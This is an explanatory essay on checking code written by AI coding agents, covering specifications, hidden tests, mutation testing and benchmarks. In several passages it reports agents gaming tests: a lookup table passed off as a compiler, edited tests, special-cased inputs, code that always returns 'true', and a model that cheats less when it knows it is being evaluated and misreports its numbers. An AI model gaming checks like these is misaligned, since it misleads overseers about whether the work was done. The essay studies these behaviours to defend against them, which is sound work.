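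A dependency update installs a newer version of a library, which is code by other people that the shop's software relies on. The test suite exposes many of the likely faults, and the shop can usually return to the old version within minutes, so running the tests and releasing to a few customers first is normally enough. But if an attacker has tampered with the new version, it could pass every test and still copy card details on its first day. For libraries that handle payment data, the shop might also scan for known malicious packages and wait a week before updating, unless the update fixes a security hole.

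Access control decides who may see or do what. One wrong line could let any customer open any other customer's orders. The shop can restore the old line in a minute, but it can't undo a stranger having read a customer's address. *AURA-Eval* (2026) distinguishes between whether someone can restore the data and whether anyone can take back the consequences. Honest customers may never notice the fault, since their own orders still open normally, so the tests must include requests that the system should refuse. Ghanem would also require a person to approve such code, after forming a view of it without seeing the agent's reasons. The size of a change doesn't show how risky it is. At Anthropic, the automated reviewer flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

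A database migration changes how a system stores its data. Suppose the agent wants to split each customer's name into two columns and delete the original column. If the split goes wrong, the shop may have to restore a backup and lose every order placed since. The shop should reduce L before it spends more on checking. The agent can test the migration on a copy of the database, add the new columns to the live one, and keep the old column for a month while a program compares it with the new ones. Only the final deletion is then irreversible, so a person can approve just that step.

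Meta sorts changes by risk on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which changes can merge without a human reviewer. It excludes some code outright, including code covered by US financial-reporting law. A machine-learning model then ranks each change by how likely it is to cause an incident. For changes from bots that use AI, typically only the safest 20% can continue, or the safest 50% if the bot's particular task has a good record. For changes by people, the default is the safest 5%. A language model then reads the code and must conclude, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, that every part belongs to a safe category such as removing unused code. A person reviews any change that fails one of these steps.

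RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Engineers reverted them at a third of the rate for other changes, and they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These figures show that RADAR can pick out low-risk changes, but not how many more faults a human reviewer would have found in them, because the comparison group consists largely of changes that RADAR classified as too risky or never handled. Measuring that would require randomly assigning eligible changes to RADAR or human review, which Adams and colleagues acknowledge they didn't do.

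### Does checking waste the speed that agents offer?

Some teams prefer to merge first and correct mistakes later. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that began with three engineers and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months, with agents writing all the code. The team let few checks block a merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that merging this way would be irresponsible in a team with low output.

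The formula supports this policy under the conditions he describes. The product was a test version for internal users and a few outside testers, so L was small and delay was the main concern. Neither is true of the shop's payment code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, similarly observes that people can skip reading code only when the stakes are low.

Expensive checks become harder to sustain as volume grows. Lee cites Anthropic's figures for its merged changes, which rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At $20 each, reviewing 30,000 changes would cost $600,000 a day. Osmani sees three options when checks can't keep up: add checking capacity, slow the agents down, or accept a lower standard.

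Automatic checks that take little effort to run can add capacity and let an agent work longer before it needs a person. Lopopolo's team wrote programs that reject code that breaks the project's design rules, and put instructions for fixing the code in the error messages the agent receives. Single runs often lasted more than six hours, many of them while the engineers slept.

Zhao and colleagues measured this benefit in a small experiment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked through sixteen steps of arithmetic, each starting from the previous answer, and got about 5% of steps wrong. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains ended correctly. With a check after every four steps that sent the model back to the last checkpoint if it found an error, 99 of another 100 did. Each checked chain took the equivalent of about 25 model calls instead of 16. The best number of steps between checks is roughly √(c/ε), where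 c is the work a check takes, measured in steps, and ε is the error rate per step. A check that takes a hundredth as much work should therefore run about ten times as often.

The arithmetic made checking unusually easy, because an ordinary program could combine four steps into one formula. Checking four steps took no more effort than checking one. When the effort of checking grows in proportion to the amount of work checked, as it roughly does when a person reads code, waiting saves no effort, and the calculation favours checking after every step.

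Long runs need very good checks. If each step has a 99.9% chance of ending up right, a thousand steps have only a 37% chance of all being right. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) argues that checks good enough to extend a run much further may cost more than the extra autonomy is worth. He expects the most economical run length to be one that still involves a person. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026) suspects that many of the long unattended runs people describe online only seem to succeed. He usually investigates such claims with mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code to see whether the tests catch them, and finds a high chance that the code is broken without its owners knowing. If an agent works for six hours without a failed check, it may have made no mistakes, or its checks may have a very low s.

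## Writing down what will count as acceptable

A check can catch bad work only if someone has stated what counts as bad. The online shop's first fix for double charges satisfies the ticket but not the sentence "a customer can buy the same gift card twice", and nobody can tell from the code which of the two is the right standard. Northeastern University's *Implementations as Formal Specifications* points out that a program that serves as its own specification is correct by definition, however badly it fails at its purpose.

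### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished three kinds of statement that people often confuse. Zave says the work matured in their paper *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997).

- A requirement is a condition that somebody wants to hold in the world outside the computer.
- A specification describes what the computer must do where it meets that world, for example in the messages it receives and sends.
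- An assumption is a claim about the world that people take to be true whatever the program does.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses the example of a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the requested floor, but the controller can only read sensors and switch the motor on and off. Its specification is to switch the motor off when the sensor at that floor turns on. This relies on the assumptions that the sensor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor and that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, which leaves it a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears and the car rises 12 inches instead, it stops almost four inches too high, although the controller still satisfies its specification.

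The three statements fit together if this condition holds:

specification + assumptions ⇒ requirement

Jackson insists that the requirement must follow from the assumptions and the specification, with no further knowledge of the world. If it does, and if the assumptions are true and the program satisfies the specification, the customer gets what they wanted.

The shop requires that each customer pay exactly once for each order. The specification might be that the server sends the bank one charge per order number. Meeting this specification ensures that the requirement is met only if the order number stays the same when a customer presses the payment button twice, and the bank carries out each charge once. If the page issues a new order number at every press, the server can satisfy its specification and still charge the customer twice.

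### Four gaps, and which of them checking can close

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) uses these distinctions to name four gaps between what people want and what happens in live use.

| Gap | Lies between | Example at the shop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people want and the specification | The ticket doesn't mention repeat purchases | A person approves what the checks must show |
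| Conformance | The specification and the program | The program sometimes sends two charges for one order number | Checking |
| Evaluation | The tests the builder can see and the specification | The program handles only the double press in the visible test | Keeping other tests from the builder |
| Model | The assumptions and live conditions | The page issues a new order number at every press | Evidence from the live system |

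Checking a program against its specification can close only the conformance gap. It can't reveal a fault in the specification or the assumptions, because it treats both as correct. Even a proof that the program satisfies the specification leaves the requirement and model gaps open.

A builder that works until the visible tests pass can stop at any program that passes them, including many wrong ones. This causes the evaluation gap, which Sion and April measure as the share of programs that pass the visible tests minus the share that pass hidden tests. The hidden tests come from the same specification, but the builder never sees them. If 95% of programs pass the visible tests and 80% pass the hidden ones, the gap is 15 percentage points. The builder can't fit its work to hidden tests, but they also cover only some of the possible inputs.

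*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes a failure that involved both the requirement gap and the model gap. An agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. Its version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The test values were predictable, so the program recalculated them whenever a test requested them. Nobody had thought to write down that a store must keep the values it receives, and the tests were based on the wrong assumption that predictable values could represent real ones.

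Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can, in general, certify that these two gaps are closed. People find it easier to judge a particular behaviour than to state the rule behind it, and a more detailed model of the world still leaves the question of what it omits. Tightly bounded tasks are the exception. For example, a specification for adding two 8-bit numbers can cover all 65,536 pairs of inputs.

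### A Verification Contract for payments

Sion and April respond to the requirement gap with a Verification Contract, which states what somebody must demonstrate before the system goes live, whereas a specification states what the system must do. For each requirement, the contract lists guarantees (claims that a check could show to be false) and the evidence that must support them. It also records questions the specification leaves open.

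One of their requirements is "Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction". Sion and April write out the guarantees only for a different requirement, about who may read documents, but the same form works for payments. Suppose the payment page attaches a key to each purchase, a label that stays the same when the customer tries again. The guarantees could be:

1. If a customer sends the same key twice, the shop records only one transaction, even if the first request timed out.
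2. This remains true if the customer logs out and back in between the two requests.
3. If two customers happen to send the same key, each gets a separate transaction.
4. If a customer sends two different keys, the shop records two transactions, even when the card and the amount match.

A verifier can tell what to look for from each guarantee, but not from a promise that the code "handles retries robustly", which no test could refute. The fourth guarantee rules out the gift-card mistake, which the original requirement permits. A server that refused every payment would also satisfy the original requirement, because it would never create a second transaction.

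For the first three guarantees, the contract could require tests that generate thousands of random sequences of paying, timing out, logging out and retrying, and count the transactions after each. It could also require these tests to catch planted faults, such as code that fails to retain old keys. The gift-card example may be enough for the fourth guarantee. Sion and April would require more evidence when the risk is higher, so a formatting tool might need only a few example tests.

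What the server should do with an empty key is an open question. If it treats an empty key like any other, a customer who makes two purchases through a page that wrongly sends empty keys pays for only one. If it ignores empty keys, a retry through that page creates a second transaction. It could also refuse the payment, which would lose the sale. An agent that has to choose may do so without telling anyone, so the contract lists the question for a person to answer.

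When the checks are finished, an assurance report gives the status of each requirement. In Sion and April's illustration, the payment requirement fails because the system stores two transactions when a request times out and the retry succeeds. The report also lists what the checks did not verify, namely simultaneous retries that reach different copies of the server, a case the test environment doesn't model. A manager who saw only a pass rate wouldn't know that this case was untested. With the list, the manager can ask for another test, accept the risk, or run payments on a single server.

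### Who approves the contract, and when

Sion and April want a person to approve the contract before any implementation exists, so that the builder can't adjust the claims to suit its code. Faulty code can also mislead a model that is writing a specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that models given incorrect programs wrote wrong specifications more often than merely weak ones. The models wrote a well-formed specification consistent with the requirement for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs.

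An agent can draft the contract, but it can't confirm that the draft matches what people want. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) notes that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, because there is nothing else to compare it with. At the shop, whoever decides how repeat purchases and refunds work should approve the contract, even if they can't read code.

The approver reads the contract instead of the code, and the contract's length depends on the number of requirements and risks. The payment requirement has four guarantees whether the agent writes 200 or 20,000 lines of code to meet them. Sion and April haven't tested this in practice, since their experiment gave verifiers the specification directly and produced no contracts. A system with hundreds of interacting requirements could still need a contract so long that people skim it.

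There is better evidence that written rules improve tests. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had models write small functions from short tickets that left out edge cases, and 30 of the 48 drafts contained bugs. Another model then wrote tests for the drafts. The first four conditions below gave the test writer different information but kept the number of tests the same.

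| What the test writer received | Buggy drafts caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The ticket, with an instruction to plan the tests first | 2 |
| The ticket, with an instruction to test edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 |
| The ticket and the rules, as a paragraph | 27 |
| The ticket and the rules, as a checklist with one test per rule | 30 |
| The same checklist without its rules on invalid inputs | 6 |

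The content of the rules mattered much more than their format. Rules that a model worked out from the ticket by itself gave only part of the benefit, because they mostly restated what the ticket already covered. Haeri and Ghelichi chose tickets with missing edge cases, which favours written rules. On eight tasks where the algorithm was the difficult part, the models made no mistakes for the tests to catch.

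### When code and tests share a misreading

Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Suppose the user means the second and the agent assumes the first. The agent writes code that returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and a test that expects the same output. The test passes, and rerunning it won't expose the mistake. A separate verifier that reads the agent's explanation before writing its own tests may adopt the same interpretation.

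People do this too. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and many of the programs failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes these shared failures partly to programmers interpreting ambiguous passages in the specification the same way.

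*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. An ambiguity about comparing angles caused some of the failures. Most came from two conditions that called for the smallest circle containing three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle passing through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Clearer wording would therefore prevent only some shared mistakes, but a worked example with those three points would have exposed the circle mistake.

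The most useful examples are those for which plausible readings of the request give different results. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a small study, 15 professional developers correctly judged whether AI-generated code was right 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

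An agent can also ask questions, although *DevIntent* (2026) reports that models rarely do so by default when a prompt is unclear. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking helps on 100 tasks based on real freelance software jobs. Agents received an incomplete request and instructions to question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking anything, 49% after asking, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. Asking closed most of the gap, but the agent failed a quarter of the tasks even with the full requirements.

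### Can anyone write it all down in advance?

Some programmers object that a complete specification takes as much work to write as the program. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) makes this case against people who hope to generate software from specification documents, and rejects their belief that such documents are simpler than code. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* replies that many different programs can satisfy one specification. A specification is detailed enough once its author would accept any reasonable program that satisfies it. For example, every correct sorting program meets the sorting checker's two conditions, that the output is in order and that it contains each item as many times as the input does.

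The objection is stronger for software that consists mostly of special cases. If the shop has 300 discount rules, a full specification has to contain all 300 and may be about as long as the code. Lahiri responds by proposing to specify only as much as the risk justifies. A team can start with a few tests at the points people are most likely to misread, add conditions that the program checks as it runs, and keep full formal specifications for the parts where failure would be most serious.

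Users who discover what they want only when they see the software are harder to plan for. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a manager who doesn't realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. They recommend using prototypes, boundary cases and examples of unacceptable behaviour to prompt such reactions earlier. Since prototypes take little effort to build with agents, the shop can try out a throwaway version, write the contract, and then have an agent build the version it will release.

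Early questions can bring out many of these requirements. In the real conversations behind Li and colleagues' tasks, clients added requirements after their first request, and an average of 69% of these appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, so the contract has to be open to revision. Krentsel and colleagues propose that an agent stop and ask when it meets a case unlike any that people have already decided, and take only reversible actions if nobody is available to answer.

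Sion and April likewise turn incidents in live use into new guarantees or open questions. Such changes need the same human approval as the original contract. If the builder could revise the contract after writing the code, it could make its own mistakes acceptable.

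## Testing the work with tests the agent cannot see or change

Most of the evidence a contract requires comes from tests. A passing suite shows that the software gave the expected results for the tested inputs. The online shop's test for double charges presses the payment button twice and checks that only one charge goes through. The agent's first rule passes because it drops any charge that repeats a recent card number and amount. A rule that dropped every second charge, whoever sent it, would also pass. So would code that recognised the test's card number and charged it only once.

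Teams often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. A line counts as covered even if no test checks its effect. Sion and April cite research that found no strong link between coverage and a suite's ability to catch faults after controlling for the number of tests.

An agent that can see the tests and keep trying until they pass may game them, which means passing them without doing the work they are meant to verify. Hidden tests can expose this.

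### How far visible tests overstate success

Researchers can measure the evaluation gap between visible and hidden tests by counting the programs that pass every test, as Sion and April do, or by counting the individual tests passed. Suppose ten agents each write payment code that passes all 20 visible tests and 34 of 40 hidden ones. Counting tests gives a gap of 100% − 85%, or 15 percentage points. Counting programs gives a gap of 100 points, because all ten programs pass the whole visible suite and none passes the whole hidden suite.

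*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks. Each task was to build a whole program, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent received a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature, while the hidden tests checked features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests checked joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and a hidden test might require all three in one query. The specification already required such combinations, and a reference program for each task passed both the visible and hidden tests.

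The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all of them passed almost every visible test, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points, depending on the procedure for choosing which drafts to develop further. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one.

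One task was to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up each program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure ranked the table above the real compiler because the table passed more of the visible tests.

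Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed when a test combined them. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the visible and hidden scores a "reward hacking gap", which seems too strong, since an honest programmer who ran out of time would also leave a gap. Either way, the shop sees a visible score that overstates how much of the program works.

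Showing the agent more demanding tests helped only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues added combined queries to the visible tests, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but similar additions increased the C compiler's gap by 25 points. In an earlier experiment, they had agents review their own work for shortcuts whenever their visible score improved. The share of tasks with a visible gain but no real one fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on one benchmark but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

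A large test suite can also omit a whole class of inputs. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler already passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs but failed about 50 of SpecBench's 299 hidden tests. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The standard suite contained only valid programs.

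### When tests contradict the instructions

An evaluation gap doesn't show whether an agent gamed the tests or left the work unfinished. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) isolated gaming by creating tasks that no agent could complete honestly. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues in open-source projects, and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench, and changed the tests to contradict the written task. One version had a single wrong expected value, and the other had two tests that required different results from the same input. They instructed agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the instructions.

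GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with conflicting tests. It passed only 2.9% of the shorter problems with one wrong value. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that handled the test inputs as special cases, or changed how the program compared values so that a wrong answer counted as right.

Zhong and colleagues also tried several defences:

- **Hiding the tests** cut cheating to almost zero, but agents also completed fewer of the original, possible tasks.
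- **Making the tests read-only** restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them. It worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing, but an agent can still write special cases for tests that it can read.
- **Letting the agent hand the task to a person** reduced GPT-5's rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.
- **Stricter instructions** reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on the shorter problems with conflicting tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench ones.

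Few real projects contain tests that contradict the ticket, so these rates don't predict how often an agent would game the shop's test suite. But they show that telling an agent not to cheat is weak protection on realistic tasks. Giving the agent an acceptable way to fail takes little effort and can help a lot.

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones seem to game tests less. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for the model. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45%, or 37.5% when discouraged. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in about 10% of runs on another benchmark, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in about 30%.

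But on one of the tasks where Fable 5.2 did cheat, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. In some runs, Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers its own code used. peralice calls this work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. If the result holds up, a low rate of cheating in an evaluation is poor evidence of how an agent behaves in ordinary work, and the shop has more reason to test the code itself.

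### Keeping hidden tests hidden, and making them fair

An agent can pass a hidden test without seeing it if it can find the answer elsewhere. The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, come from past changes to real projects, so a project's version history may contain the solution. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says its team found runs that exploited this history and network access, then removed the history from the agent's working copy and blocked the network. A company has the same problem if it keeps its hidden tests in a folder the agent can search.

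The shop also gradually reveals its hidden tests if it sends the agent the full test after each failure. Sion and April would send only a short counterexample that gives the input, what the program did, and the guarantee it broke. The agent can still write a special case for that input, so the shop should keep other tests of the same guarantee hidden.

Hidden tests may also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, which causes false rejections. Others checked too little of the requested feature, which causes false acceptances. The audit combined automated screening with reviews of each suspect task by five experienced engineers. An agent that can't see a test can't point out that it is unfair, so someone else has to look for these mistakes.

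*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical way to test the checks themselves. Each task's writer tries to pass the checks with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference one. The checks are too weak if the wrong solution passes and too strict if the correct one fails. The shop could write one payment program that always refuses the second purchase, and another that prevents double charges correctly but words its error messages differently.

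### Would a maintainer accept code that passes?

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, may reject code that passes every test. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often this happens. METR recruited four active maintainers from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents had written to fix issues in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had screened for unfair tests. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. METR didn't tell the reviewers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

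The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure as a baseline and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it. Suppose an agent's work passes the automatic tests on 60% of issues, and maintainers accept it on 25%. The raw gap is 35 points, but dividing 25% by 68% gives 37%, which reduces the gap to 23 points. Across the five models in the study, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. Even after the adjustment, roughly half the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

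Some rejections were for code quality problems, such as ignoring the project's conventions. Others were for changes that broke something else or didn't properly fix the issue, which better tests might have caught.

METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor would usually revise a rejected change. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. The reviewers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. Those patches averaged about 17 changed lines, so the results may not apply to larger work. The study used agents from 2024 and 2025, the newest running Claude Sonnet 4.5.

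FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, applies a similar standard to newer models. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, including writing the criteria for a change they would merge. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, such as behaving correctly or leaving unrelated files alone. Otherwise, it receives a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

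In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For a warning several lines long, it used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same as if every line had gone through the function, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had decided that this fault would block the work from being accepted.

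Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and more blockers than the previous version. Its criteria now also cover thoroughness, so if a ticket describes a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the earlier one. The scores can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because they aren't acceptance rates and the tasks are deliberately hard. They do show that leading models still fell well short of these maintainers' standards shortly before Fable 5.2 appeared.

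Merged human code also has faults. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition reports that its reviews often found edge cases in the originals. One automated review found a security vulnerability, which the company reported to the project.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing works as follows.

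1. Start with code that passes the suite.
2. Make a copy with one small fault, called a mutant, for example by deleting a line or replacing "less than" with "greater than".
3. Run the suite on the copy. If any test fails, the suite has caught the fault.
4. Repeat this with many different faults. The share that the suite catches is its mutation score.
5. Examine each fault that it missed, and add a test unless the change makes no difference to what the program does.

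Suppose the shop now has correct payment code. If a customer has already used a purchase key, the code returns the earlier transaction. Otherwise it charges the card and saves the key. The table shows which of three planted faults each test catches.

| Planted fault | Double press | Two identical gift cards | Two customers with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code never saves the key | Caught | Missed | Missed |
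| It compares card and amount instead of keys | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| It ignores which customer sent the key | Missed | Missed | Caught |

With only the double-press test, the mutation score is one in three, even if that test runs every line of the code. All three tests together catch all the planted faults. The score also gives the shop an estimate of s, the share of bad changes that a check catches, at least for faults like the planted ones. Sion and April cite evidence that test suites that catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults. In their own experiment, agents wrote correct programs, but the agents' tests missed some of the 46 planted faults. Those tests would also miss a later change that introduced one of the missed faults.

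Mutation testing only alters existing code, so if the agent never considered empty keys, no mutant will show that the tests ignore them. The method also treats the current behaviour as correct, so if the tests expected the shop to drop the second gift card, the agent's original rule could get a perfect score. It can also be slow. Running a two-minute suite on 1,000 mutants takes about 33 hours of computing, although a team can do the runs in parallel and restrict them to recently changed code.

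To judge tests that an agent has written for its own fix, FrontierCode uses a version of this check that takes much less work. It runs the tests on the unfixed code, where they must fail, because a test that passes both before and after a bug fix is no evidence that the agent fixed anything.

### Generated inputs and general rules

Whoever writes an ordinary test has to think of each case to check. In property-based testing, they state a rule that should always hold, and a program generates inputs to look for one that breaks it. For payments, the rule could be that the number of transactions equals the number of distinct pairs of customer and key.

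Suppose the generator produces a sequence in which Ann pays with key A, the request times out, she retries with key A, Ben pays with his own key A, and Ann makes another purchase with key B. There should be three transactions, one for each pair of customer and key (Ann–A, Ben–A and Ann–B). If Ann's two purchases are for the same amount on the same card, the agent's first rule records only two transactions. The testing tool can then remove steps one at a time, as long as the test still fails, until only Ann's purchases with keys A and B are left. This reproduces the gift-card mistake without anyone having to think of gift cards.

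Fresh random inputs also make it much harder for an agent to pass by memorising answers. A table of stored outputs, like the one Codex built, is useless for a program that didn't exist when the agent made the table. The generator still has to produce the right kinds of input. If it picks purchase amounts at random between one cent and $1,000, two identical purchases will rarely occur close together, so the shop should make it repeat amounts often. Even a large run can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one input in a million, 10,000 independent inputs have only about a 1% chance of exposing it.

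When nobody knows the exact answer for a generated input, metamorphic testing compares the results of related inputs. The shop may not know which products a search for "red shoes" should return, but adding a price limit of $50 should never make new products appear.

### Comparing with a second program

Differential testing means giving two programs the same inputs and investigating any difference in their results. The second program might be an earlier version, a slower but simpler one, or an established product. The shop could replay 10,000 past orders through its old payment code and the agent's new code, with a simulated bank in place of the real one. If the results differ for 40 orders, someone can look at just those. Perhaps 37 are double presses, which the new code is supposed to handle differently, but three are repeat gift-card purchases, which it should handle as the old code did.

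When two programs give different outputs, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. They can also agree and both be wrong, because the old and new code may share a fault, and even separately written programs can share one when their authors misread the same passage. Comparison works best for rewrites, where the old program defines most of what the new one should do.

One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, asks for a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. According to Cognition, one hidden check compares the replacement's results with the original's, and another requires the replacement to be at least 5,000 times faster. When peralice ran the task with a higher speed target, Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the timed part of the program. The comparison checked whether the answers were right, but it did not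 prevent the agent from gaming the timing.

### A software factory without code review

StrongDM relies on tests more heavily than most companies. Its AI team, which began with three people in July 2025, builds software that manages people's access to services such as Slack and Google Drive. The team's co-founder, McCarthy (2026), states its two rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*: people must not write code, and they must not review it.

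The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true". The team then wrote scenarios describing what a user wants to accomplish from start to finish, and often kept them outside the code so the agents building the software would not see them. One scenario might have a new employee request a budget spreadsheet, receive access, and lose it after leaving the company. A language model judges whether each run would probably satisfy the user, and the team calls the share of runs that would "satisfaction".

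Running these scenarios on the real services would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the team had agents build working copies of six outside services, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the agents started from the services' public documentation and aimed for full compatibility with the popular software libraries that connect to them. The copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and simulate failures it couldn't safely cause on a live service.

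This is verification even though nobody reads the code, because the software has to succeed in scenarios that its builder ideally can't see. A team could make any release depend on the result. But the trusted base is large and includes the scenarios, the copied services and the model that judges the runs. If the copy of Google Drive removes access immediately while the real service takes a minute, a scenario can pass in the copy and fail for a customer. StrongDM is also trusting its agents on anything that no scenario covers.

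An average is also a weak standard for access control. The 30 failures in the example might all be confusing messages, or one of them might let a former employee read the payroll. Even 3,000 independent runs without a failure would only show that the failure rate for runs of that kind is probably below 0.1%. At 100,000 requests a month, that could still mean up to 100 failures.

McCarthy gives no count of defects in live use, no comparison with reviewed code, and no figures for how closely the copies match the real services or how often the judging model is wrong. Willison visited the team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations, which show that the system ran but not how many faults it missed. He also questions the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room to improve, and Willison calculates that $1,000 a day comes to about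 $20,000 a month per engineer. Neither McCarthy nor Willison settles who would be responsible for a fault in code that nobody had read.

StrongDM could find out much of what is missing by planting faults in its own product. It might make one version that keeps a former employee's access and another that confuses two people with the same name, then count how many the scenarios reject. It could also replay a sample of scenarios on test accounts with the real services and record each way the services behave differently from the copies.

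## Giving the checking to a separate agent

Planted faults can show how good a set of tests is, but in an ordinary coding session the builder writes those tests. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens when an agent has only its own tests to go by. They gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left by earlier requests, and submitted its work when it believed it had finished. Hidden tests graded every request, but the agent never saw the results. On average, 51% of the chains ended with code that passed every hidden test. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code.

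In another trial, the researchers told the agent whenever its work failed verification and gave it one chance to repair it. Completion rose to 59%. But the researchers detected those failures with tests that the projects' developers had written, and the online shop has no such tests for a new feature. A separate agent could write them, but its checks would help only if it doesn't repeat the builder's mistakes.

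### Three kinds of separation

The engineering standard IEEE 1012 defines independent verification as work by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Sion and April adapt this to agents by asking what the verifier may see, who starts and stops it, and what it is rewarded for.

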